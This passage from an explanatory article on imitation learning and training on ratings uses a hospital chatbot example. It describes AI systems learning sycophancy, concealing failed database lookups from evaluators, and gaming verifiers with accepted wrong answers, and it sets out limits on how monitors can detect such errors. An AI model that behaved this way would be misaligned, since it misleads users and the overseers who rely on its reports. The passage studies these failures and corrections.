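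The second experiment used GSM-8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which Cobbe and colleagues had seen accuracy rise and then fall. The demonstrator was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the learner was a version with 270 million. The researchers created noise by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The demonstrator solved about 60 percent of the test problems at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 it solved none and often produced strings of random characters.

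The learner solved 9 percent of the problems before training. After copying the temperature-4 demonstrations it solved none, and standard on-policy distillation did no better. NAIL raised it above 9 percent, even though the demonstrator itself solved none. A higher temperature flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order, so the demonstrator's probabilities were still useful for choosing each next step when the text so far made sense. With the temperature-1 demonstrator, all the querying methods did much better than copying, and the best reached about 40 percent. The theory of clean demonstrators does not predict that gap, which probably arose because the smaller learner could not fully represent the larger demonstrator.

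### When the demonstrator knows more than the copy

A copy can also fail to match its demonstrator because it has less information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a car that learns from video of human drivers. The drivers heard other cars' horns and reacted to them, but the video has no sound.

Suppose the doctor has each patient's chart open while she answers. She recommends the full dose of a drug to the 80 percent of patients with healthy kidneys and half the dose to the 20 percent with kidney disease, and she is always right. The developers train the copy on the questions and answers without the charts. The copy matches her best by recommending the full dose 80 percent of the time and the half dose 20 percent of the time, regardless of the patient. It then gives the half dose to a fifth of the patients with healthy kidneys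 and the full dose to four fifths of the others, so it is wrong for 32 percent of patients. If it always gives the most common answer instead, it is wrong for the 20 percent with kidney disease. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes the general effect, in which a copy that cannot see what the demonstrator saw averages over the possibilities.

The error can grow as the conversation continues. In the training data, every patient who received the half dose had kidney disease. A copy that has just recommended the half dose by chance may therefore treat its own choice as evidence that the patient has kidney disease, and go on to recommend kidney tests and a special diet. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions. They arise only when a hidden factor influenced the demonstrator's actions, because her actions then carried information about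 that factor that the copy's actions do not. The paper proposes training the system to learn about its situation only from the effects of its actions, never from the fact that it took them.

More data of the same kind does not help, because the charts are missing from every example. Adding information to each example can help or hurt. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that copies sometimes did worse when they could see more, both in standard control tasks and in realistic driving. Suppose the hospital adds each patient's previous dose to the records. The doctor usually repeats that dose, because the patient's condition has usually not changed. A copy that learns to repeat the previous dose will predict her answers very well. Once the copy is in use, however, the previous dose is its own, so it will keep repeating any mistake it makes.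 The researchers were able to identify the features that drove the demonstrator's choices by letting the copy act in the environment or by querying the demonstrator.

Sometimes the copy can work out what it is missing. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* trains a second model to infer the hidden factor from what has happened so far, which for the hospital might mean guessing at kidney disease from the patient's earlier messages. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also uses the history, but separates factors that the demonstrator saw from factors that neither the demonstrator nor the copy saw, since the latter produce misleading correlations in the data and need a different correction. For single decisions, *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test of whether imitation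 is possible from the demonstrations and a diagram of which factors influence which. Developers must know enough about the demonstrator's work to draw that diagram.

In language models, the missing information can be a fact. If the doctor writes about a new drug that was absent from the model's earlier training, the model cannot connect her answer to anything it has learned. Many researchers have suspected that such examples teach models to make unfounded statements. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the rest. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers about facts it had learned earlier rose linearly.

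That result fits the suspicion, but a later study points to a different mechanism. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared several explanations, including the idea that the model copies a habit of unfounded assertion, and found that a main cause was interference between similar facts. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the city's name with a meaningless code, the mistakes did not appear, even with many new facts. Under either explanation, training can make the copy less accurate even if every demonstration is correct. An auditor who checked only the doctor's answers would miss this, and would need to test the copy itself, including on subjects the doctor never wrote about.

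## Mathematical results on approval: which misjudgments grow

Guarantees for a system that copies a demonstrator start from a single number, the demonstrator's performance. When a system seeks approval instead, we can predict very little from the evaluator's overall error rate. If a doctor misjudges 5 percent of answers, her mistakes may ruin the system or do it no harm, depending on which answers she overrates and how often the system already gives them.

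### The covariance rule

Suppose a patient tells the hospital's chatbot that antibiotics will clear up her cold. Before any training on ratings, the chatbot agrees with her 20 percent of the time and corrects her otherwise. The reward model fitted to the doctor's choices scores agreeing one point higher than correcting. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy, which here means endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed.

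Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reweights the starting answers exponentially by score, as in the worked example. Shapira and colleagues write the factor as e^(βr), where r is the score and β is now 1 divided by the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means more pressure. With a lead of one point, flattery's share becomes

0.2e^β / (0.2e^β + 0.8)

which is 40 percent at β = 1, 65 percent at β = 2 and 93 percent at β = 4.

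The same step works for any trait and any set of scores. Let g measure the trait, for instance 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a frank one, and let w = e^(βr). Writing E for an average over the starting policy's answers, the new policy's average of g is E[gw] / E[w]. Subtracting the old average gives

change in the trait = (E[gw] − E[g]·E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

E[w] is always positive, so a trait spreads exactly when it is positively correlated with weight among the answers the system already gives. In the patient's case at β = 1, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (e − 1), or 0.275, and E[w] is 1.34. Dividing the covariance by E[w] gives the rise of 20 points.

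The product 0.2 × 0.8 in that calculation would be largest if the system were equally likely to choose either response. If a chatbot starts out flattering 1 percent of the time, the same one-point lead raises that to only 2.7 percent at β = 1, but to 60 percent at β = 5.

Under weak pressure, w is close to 1 + βr, and the trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average. Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter more than the average, so a trait that spread under weak pressure can become rarer. Suppose flattering answers always score 1, while nine frank answers in ten score 0 and the tenth, which explains the difference between viruses and bacteria especially well, scores 3. Frank answers average only 0.3, so flattery rises from 20 percent of answers to 23 percent at β = 0.5. At β = 2, the excellent frank answers make up most of the total, and flattery falls to 4 percent.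 If flattering and frank answers trade scores, the same arithmetic describes a system that improves under light pressure and then fails under strong pressure, as in the invented case of the doctor's convincing errors.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer beats the N − 1 other draws with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws may be the winner, so

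change in the trait = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

provided that no two answers tie. Only the ranking enters this formula. If every flattering answer outscores every frank one, flattery's share is 1 − 0.8^N, or 59 percent at N = 4, whether the lead is one point or a hundredth of a point. Reinforcement learning with a penalty is gentler on small leads. A lead of a tenth of a point moves flattery only from 20 to 22 percent at β = 1.

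### From biased choices to a biased score

The one-point lead has to come from somewhere, and Shapira and colleagues trace it to the comparisons that train the reward model. Only mixed pairs matter, meaning pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, their bias statistic is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

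If the standard formula for turning scores into preferences describes the raters correctly and the developers have unlimited comparisons, B equals the difference between the average scores of the two kinds of answer. A doctor who picks the flattering answer 73 percent of the time produces the one-point lead. One who picks it 60 percent of the time produces a lead of 0.4, whose effect grows in the same way. It raises flattery from 20 percent to 27 percent at β = 1 and to about 65 percent at β = 5.

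B is an average of log odds, so its sign can differ from what a simple count of wins would suggest. Suppose raters choose agreeing answers 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1 percent of the time in the rest, where the agreeing answer is grossly servile. Agreement still wins 54 percent of all mixed pairs. But B is slightly negative, because the formula gives the servile answers a very low score to account for their lopsided losses. Light pressure therefore reduces agreement on average.

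If the reward model can't reproduce the raters' choices, the average gap in scores may fall short of B. The paper bounds the difference between the two using the reward model's average error on mixed pairs, and gives an example in which the gap and B have opposite signs. In that example, the raters usually prefer answer b to d, d to c, and c to b, a cycle that no set of scores can represent.

Balancing the topics in the training data does not necessarily remove the bias. Raters may favor answers that agree with the user whether the user thinks a drug is dangerous or harmless, so a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from data that cover both sides equally. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favor agreement either because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The second possibility leads them to conjecture that flattery will grow faster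 when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but they did not test this.

### What happens on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. Agreement scored higher on average than correction on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

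The figure was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Even the largest had only about 7 billion, and companies often use much bigger ones. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different writing styles, and the reward models may have given higher scores for the warmer style rather than for the agreement.

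The next test used the sign of the gap to predict whether flattery would increase or decrease. The researchers divided the prompts into those where agreement scored higher and those where correction did, and applied best-of-N to both groups. As N grew, flattery became more common in the first group and less common in the second. The theorem requires this decrease, because the same selection reduces flattery wherever the ratings favor the truth. Because the gaps came from answers by a different language model, they seem to reflect the reward model's preferences more than the habits of one answering model.

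An average over all prompts can hide both movements. Suppose flattery starts at 20 percent on every prompt, leads by one point on 35 percent of prompts, and trails by one point on the rest.

| Pressure (β) | Flattery where it leads | Flattery where it trails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% | 25% |
| 4 | 93% | under 1% | 33% |

At β = 1 the overall rate has hardly changed, although flattery has doubled on a third of the prompts. With more pressure, the overall rate approaches 35 percent. The system then flatters on nearly every prompt where the ratings reward flattery and on almost none of the others, so its mistakes are much more predictable than the copy's.

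The theorem also yields the smallest correction that stops the growth, meaning the one that changes the trained policy least. For the patient's question, the developers would subtract one point from every answer that endorses the mistake. Flattery would then stay at its starting rate of 20 percent, because the correction cancels only the amplification. The correction requires a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and training against an imperfect detector gives the system new errors to exploit.

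### A trait can spread under a correct reward

The covariance rule does not require the evaluator to be wrong. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version for a single training step:

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is the trait's score for an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. It holds for any update that only reweights answers that were already possible and leaves each answer's trait score unchanged, even if the update falls far short of the optimal policy in Shapira and colleagues' theorem.

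The researchers tested it on a language model with half a billion parameters, which they trained by reinforcement learning to do multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training. Afterwards, they offered wrong suggestions to see whether changing the suggestion changed the model's answer.

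Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no suggestions, showed almost no such effect. With four options, a random suggestion is right a quarter of the time, so deferring helped in training only when the suggestions were right more often than chance. The covariance, summed over the training steps, matched the measured change in deference to within about 3 percentage points.

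This means a doctor at the hospital who never misjudges an answer can still train a chatbot to defer to patients. If the patients in the training data are usually right, answers that agree with them usually deserve high ratings. The chatbot learns to agree, which does harm when a patient is wrong. The ratings contain no mistakes to correct, so the hospital would need to add cases in which the patient is wrong.

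The equation explains a change after it happens but does not forecast the next one, because the correlations shift as the policy changes. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model as it learned school mathematics. Features that correlated with high reward at the start generally grew, but the features mostly stopped changing after three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework that quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more common.

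### Harmful, harmless and helpful misjudgments

Shapira and colleagues' formula describes where training ends if it reaches the optimum. Real training stops after a limited time, so the path it takes also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies that path for policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models.

In the simplest version of their model, training raises an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

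π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r(y) its score. An answer gains support if it scores above the system's current average, but the speed also depends on how often the system gives it.

Suppose the best answer to a patient's question asks about kidney disease and then gives a dose. It scores 1, and the chatbot initially gives it 1 percent of the time. A mediocre answer, which tells the patient to ring the pharmacy, scores 0.8 and starts at 20 percent. All other answers score −1. The average score is then −0.62, and training pushes the mediocre answer up about 18 times as fast as the best one. Soon the chatbot sends nearly everyone to the pharmacy. Its average score is close to 0.8, the best answer has become even rarer, and further training hardly changes how often the chatbot gives each answer.

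If the doctor had wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, training would have moved straight toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such a mistake can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They sort misjudgments by their effect on how quickly true quality improves:

| Misjudgment | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | The system gives it often enough to learn from it | Harmful: training can settle on the bad answer |
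| A bad answer scores above the starting average but below the best one | It starts out more common than the best answer | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score below the starting average | It is not the best answer | Usually harmless: training does not make it more common |
| An answer gets a wrong score of any size | The system almost never gives it | Harmless for a limited time |
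| A mediocre answer gets a low score | It starts out more common than the best answer | Can help: training no longer stalls on it |

The theorem guarantees that a misrated answer stays unimportant only if the answer's starting probability is small enough, and the probability required shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A hospital that trains ten times as long therefore can't assume that the same rare answers are still harmless.

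Similarity between answers also complicates the table. The proof of the helpful case assumes that making one answer more likely does not directly make another more likely. In a real network, learning to give the mediocre answer may also make a similar but better answer more likely, and marking down the mediocre answer would then be an ordinary, harmful mistake.

Shang and colleagues tested the theory by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, treating a separate reward model's scores as the truth. The usual way to judge a reward model is to count how often it ranks a worse answer above a better one. They stopped counting such an error when the worse answer still scored below the language model's average. The revised count was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the most improvement, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below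 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to rare answers did not help consistently, even though errors on them are harmless according to the theory. The classification therefore explains how a misjudgment can help, but it does not give developers a reliable way to pick a reward model.

Their other experiment is closer to the pharmacy example. A model had to satisfy two constraints in the same response, one of which might be to start with a verb. When the model initially found one constraint much easier, giving half credit for each sometimes led it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success taught it both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. But half credit sometimes taught both constraints when the all-or-nothing reward failed.

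### A ceiling on the damage

None of these results caps the damage when nobody knows which answers the evaluator overrates. The KL divergence provides a cap that needs no such knowledge. Suppose true quality always lies within a range of width R, and training has moved the policy by a divergence of k from its start. Then

fall in average quality ≤ R · √(k/2)

The proof has two steps. Let d be the share of probability that has to move from some answers to others to turn the old policy into the new one. Moving probability from the best possible answer to the worst lowers quality by R per unit moved, so quality falls by at most R·d. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then bounds d by √(k/2).

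When answers are either right or wrong, R is 1, and the cap on lost accuracy is 10 percentage points at k = 0.02, 50 points at k = 0.5 and 100 points at k = 2. From k = 2 onward, the cap rules nothing out. If the starting policy is imperfect, the cap stops being useful at a smaller k. For example, a copy that is right 70 percent of the time can't lose more than 70 points, and the cap reaches that figure at k = 0.98.

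Language models can easily exceed these values. The divergence adds up over the pieces of an answer, so an average of 0.01 per piece comes to 2 over 200 pieces. For best-of-N, the general upper limit on the divergence, ln N, exceeds 2 once N reaches 8.

Even where the cap is informative, it is often far above the actual loss. In the invented example of the doctor's convincing errors, the error rate rose 5 points, from 30 to 35 percent, under a penalty that allowed a divergence of about 0.62. The cap for that divergence is 56 points. It is this loose because it must hold for every possible evaluator, including one who deliberately prefers the worst answers.

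The formula puts the same limit on gains in quality. At k = 0.02, quality can't rise by more than 10 points, so a KL budget small enough to rule out serious damage also rules out a large improvement.

### Rare, very large misratings

Developers hope that the penalty will limit the damage and also steer training toward answers that are truly better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether training improves true quality depends on how the largest errors are distributed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

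A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the starting policy. It behaves almost exactly as before, but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score.

The arithmetic shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. To raise the average score by 10, the policy can give answers that score above t with probability 10/t. The table compares a heavy tail, where a fraction 1/t³ of the starting policy's answers score above t, with a light tail, where the fraction is e^(−t).

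| Score exceeded (t) | How often the new policy exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | about 10 |

With the light tail, higher-scoring answers are so much rarer to begin with that seeking them out doesn't reduce the penalty for a given gain in score. With the heavy tail, seeking them out achieves the same gain with almost no penalty, so the gain outweighs the penalty at any fixed penalty weight.

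If the large scores come from errors, the score rises but the average answer is no better than before. It can't be much worse either, because the penalty still caps the loss. At k = 0.0003, average quality can fall by only about 1 percent of its range, though a loss of that size could still mean one disastrous answer in a hundred.

Heavy tails do not guarantee that training will find these policies, because other policies also score well. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing under a fixed penalty. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. The policy can then raise its score by making its rare overrated answers more extreme, and offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall.

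The result can be much better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the doctor's errors average zero at every level of quality, but vary widely for mediocre answers and little for all others. The highest scores can then go to mediocre answers she happened to overrate.

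Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. Scores for ordinary text written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. For random strings of text, the result was ambiguous for one of the models. A search for high-scoring strings also found nothing dangerous. Producing the best string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and later reward models may behave differently.

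Reward models without heavy tails can still fail, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found when true quality fell under optimization pressure. Kwa and colleagues attribute such failures to the kind of correlation between error and quality that the covariance rule describes, where the features that earn an answer undeserved points also make it worse.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the scores to a fixed range, as when the doctor rates answers from 0 to 1. This works well if true quality has natural limits. But profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, so a capped score would give a trading system no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

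### Measuring from the demonstrator

If imitation comes first, the two kinds of guarantee can be added together:

final quality ≥ demonstrator's quality − shortfall of the copy − R · √(k/2)

Suppose the doctor answers 70 percent of questions correctly, her copy scores at most 2 points lower, and training on ratings then moves the copy by k = 0.02, which can lower its accuracy by at most 10 points. The final system is right at least 70 − 2 − 10 = 58 percent of the time.

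More demonstrations reduce the first subtraction, the copy's shortfall, if the model can represent the doctor's behavior. Only staying closer to the copy reduces the second, which comes from the model's divergence from the copy. More or better ratings do not reduce it, because the formula has no term for the ratings. Under the conditions that Foster and colleagues set out, the copy's shortfall need not grow as consultations get longer, but the divergence adds up over every message.

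One practical advantage of the second subtraction is that developers can estimate k. Both policies are networks that assign a probability to every answer, so developers can sample answers from the new policy and average the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. They have no comparable way to learn how likely a human doctor would have been to give each answer.

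## Why evaluators miss the errors that training selects

Developers can't tell which of a system's new answers are wrong just from knowing how far it has moved from its starting point. Having the doctor reread a sample may not help either. In the worked example, she needs to read 11 of the copy's answers for a 95 percent chance of finding an error she recognizes, but about 13 billion of the answers selected by best-of-16.

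### How selection hides errors

The general argument runs as follows:

1. An imperfect system gives some wrong answers that the evaluator recognizes and some that she doesn't.
2. Training makes the errors she recognizes rarer, because she scores them low.
3. The probability they lose goes to answers she approves of, including the errors she doesn't recognize.
4. Unrecognized errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

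This can happen even while the system improves. Suppose the doctor can't tell convincing errors from right answers and gives both the same score. Training cuts plain errors from 25 percent of answers to 2.5 percent. Right answers and convincing errors grow in proportion, from 70 percent to 91 percent and from 5 percent to 6.5 percent. The total error rate falls from 30 percent to 9 percent, but the doctor now catches only 28 percent of the errors, down from 83 percent. She would report a tenfold drop in errors when the actual drop was about threefold.

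The share of errors an evaluator catches depends on the system as well as on her skill, so developers can't measure it before training and assume it still holds afterwards. Experiments with human judges have also found that this share falls after training.

The third step is the weakest. A chatbot that learns to avoid doses the doctor knows are wrong might become more careful with doses in general, which would also make the errors she can't see rarer.

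### When accepted errors outgrow right answers

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this hopeful outcome fails. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program called a verifier passes or fails each output, for instance by running code against a set of tests. The same mathematics applies to a doctor who only passes or fails answers.

Let p be the share of outputs that pass and q the share of passing outputs that are wrong. Right answers then make up p(1 − q) of all outputs. Training pushes p up, but right answers become rarer whenever

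p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

Whether q grows depends on two effects, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias arises because accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of passing outputs, so it gets stronger as they become more common. Leakage is the side effect on accepted errors when training favors right answers over rejected ones. If the same change also favors accepted errors over right answers, leakage is positive and adds to the problem. For the chatbot that becomes more careful in general, leakage is negative and can outweigh hack bias.

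In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues started with two thirds of outputs passing and varied the share of passing outputs that were wrong. When that share was 10 percent, right answers became steadily more common. At 30 percent, they became more common and then less common, and at 50 percent they became less common throughout.

The simplest case has one right answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own logit. The logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to right answers then changes at the rate

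(1 − p) · (probability of the accepted error − probability of the right answer)

Correct answers and errors that the evaluator accepts earn the same reward, but training widens the lead of whichever is more common. If the chatbot answers a hard question correctly 1 percent of the time and with an accepted error 5 percent of the time, training raises the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers above the original five to one.

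### Limits on detection from the training record

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of training is not enough for developers to find accepted errors. The record they assume includes every prompt, output and verdict, and all the network's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

Two hypothetical hospitals have the same doctor, chatbot and patients, and the same random numbers in training. At hospital A, the guideline the doctor follows is sound and every answer she approves is right. At hospital B, new research has overturned the guideline, so some of the answers she approves are wrong. Training uses only her verdicts, which are the same at both hospitals, so the two training records are identical. An alarm that depends only on the record goes off at both hospitals or at neither, so its detection rate at B equals its false-alarm rate at A.

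A monitor can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. A hospital C could also have the same record as B, even if the accepted answers that are right at B are wrong at C, and vice versa. Any guess a monitor makes from this record about an accepted answer is right at one of these two hospitals and wrong at the other, so the monitor must be wrong at least half the time at one of them.

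The same swap defeats any method, including the KL penalty, that uses only the record to reduce accepted errors without losing right answers. A change that achieves this at B has the opposite effect at C.

The proofs assume that the verifier and the range of prompts stay fixed, and that nobody supplies information about correctness beyond the verdicts. They also cover only guarantees that must hold in every possible case. A monitor with some knowledge of pharmacology could dismiss hospital C as absurd, and might well catch errors at hospital B. The theorems allow for such a monitor, but they show that more logging, longer training or better statistics on the same verdicts can't replace its knowledge.

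The argument applies equally to imitation. When an AI is trained on the doctor's own answers, the training record is the same whether her beliefs are true or false.

### Correcting the system with audits

Moya and colleagues therefore use audits of accepted outputs. At each training step, their correction adds a push that makes the audited errors less likely. This push could also make right answers less likely, because the same network produces both. To avoid this, they remove the part of the push that would change the overall pass rate. Every passing output is either right or an accepted error, so if the pass rate stays constant, making accepted errors less likely makes right answers more likely by the same amount.

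Under certain conditions, the share of wrong answers among passing outputs after training time t is at most

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on the errors, and D is an upper bound on the pressure toward errors from the verifier's rewards. If D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, the limit settles at 10 percent, and doubling λ halves it. The guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted error the system produces and the correction to keep its effect throughout training. It also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that training moves in exact, infinitely small steps.

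The researchers tested the method without those idealizations on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted a wrong answer whenever the model copied the hint. The researchers first trained the model to imitate demonstrations, of which 30 percent were right, 30 percent copied the hint and 40 percent had a wrong last pair. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, with and without audits.

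| Stage | Right | Accepted errors | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 30.5% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.6% |
| With all accepted outputs audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| With a quarter of them audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The verifier caught 44 percent of the model's wrong outputs after imitation but less than 1 percent after reinforcement learning, although the verifier had not changed.

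Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took only 72 audits per run on average. A real hospital would probably need more, because the audits in this task were never wrong and almost all the accepted errors came from a single habit, copying the hint, so each audited error gave the model information about nearly all the others. Holding the pass rate constant mattered less than the theory suggests. Training against audited errors without holding it constant was slower at first but reached 98.4 percent right answers with full auditing.

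### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A verifier that checks only two of twelve digits misses any error in the other ten. People have the same problem when an AI system searches the web or runs commands out of their sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes an evaluator who sees only part of what the system does, forms a belief about the rest, and rates accordingly.

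Suppose the hospital's chatbot looks up drug interactions in a database before answering, and the doctor sees only the answer. An answer after a successful lookup is worth 1. When the lookup fails, the chatbot can admit it, which is worth 0.4 because the patient then calls the pharmacy, or it can answer as if the lookup had succeeded, which is worth 0.1. If the doctor believes that 80 percent of answers that don't mention a failure followed a successful lookup, she rates each of them 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. That is higher than the 0.4 for admitting a failure, so training teaches the chatbot not to admit failures.

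A more suspicious doctor creates a different problem. If she puts the figure at 20 percent, she rates a plain answer that admits no failure 0.28, whether or not the lookup worked. The chatbot therefore does better by admitting failures. When a lookup succeeds, it can prove this by pasting the whole database record into its answer. If having to read the record reduces the answer's value to the patient to 0.7, she rates it 0.7, and training favors it over the plain answer, which is worth 1 to the patient but rated only 0.28.

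Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In their examples, an assistant that installs software can either suppress error messages or fill the log with unnecessary detail. "Deceptive" describes the false belief that the behavior produces and the reward it earns, and doesn't imply that the system intends to deceive.

They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the behavior that looks best and the behavior that is best differ, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The proof rests on an identity:

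average apparent value − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more than it does the best policy, or underestimate it less.

If the doctor reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the chatbot hid its failures, her ratings would be right on average and the gap would disappear. But training changes how often the chatbot hides them, so she would have to know the new rate each time it changed.

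Developers could instead try to correct for the evaluator's limited view, but her ratings may not contain enough information, even if the developers know exactly what she believes on seeing each answer. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Her choices then reveal only an average of the values of these two cases, and a reward function that strongly favors suppression fits those choices as well as the true one. In four toy settings with simulated evaluators, standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

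### Errors that raters share

Adding raters helps less the more often they make the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors, a standard formula from survey statistics converts n raters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material, under the same employer and schedule, may push many professional raters toward the same kind of answer, such as one that offers immediate emotional validation. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

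Averaging ratings also doesn't remove a bias that raters share, however many raters there are. If strain affects 20 percent of ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall preference for that answer rises from 50 percent to 53. The reward model then scores such answers about 0.12 higher. By the exponential rule for reinforcement learning, a pressure of β = 5 would raise their share of outputs from 20 percent to 31 percent. Checking whether raters agree would not expose the bias, because raters who share it agree with one another. Nobody has measured these quantities in real preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and propose ways to test it.

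Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten open-weight language models to judge which of two answers was better. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. More accurate judges were no more independent. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

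Combining AI judges' votes more cleverly does little to correct the errors they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel's nine votes were worth about two independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Some questions divided people too, so part of the shared "error" may be reasonable disagreement with the majority.

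Agreement with people doesn't guarantee that models make independent errors either. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, language models agreed with human judges about as well as the humans agreed with each other, yet two of the models shared about two thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

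All these figures describe judges rating outputs that nobody had optimized to win their approval. If developers train a system to win a panel's unanimous approval, the errors that remain are the ones every member misses. The panel then agrees more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence that an output is correct.

### Copied false beliefs and outside auditors

Demonstrators are no better than evaluators at noticing their own false beliefs. If a doctor writes a wrong dose because of an outdated guideline, she will also approve it when she reviews the answers of an AI trained to copy her. But copying doesn't tend to replace errors she can see with errors she can't. A pharmacologist who doesn't share her belief will find the wrong dose about as often in the AI's answers as in hers.

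Moya and colleagues' experiment shows how much imitating an overseer can differ from seeking its approval. When 30 percent of the demonstrations copied a hint, 39.1 percent of the imitating model's outputs were errors that the verifier accepted. When 40 percent did, the figure was 49.2 percent. Reinforcement learning on the same verifier then raised accepted errors above 97 percent in both cases.

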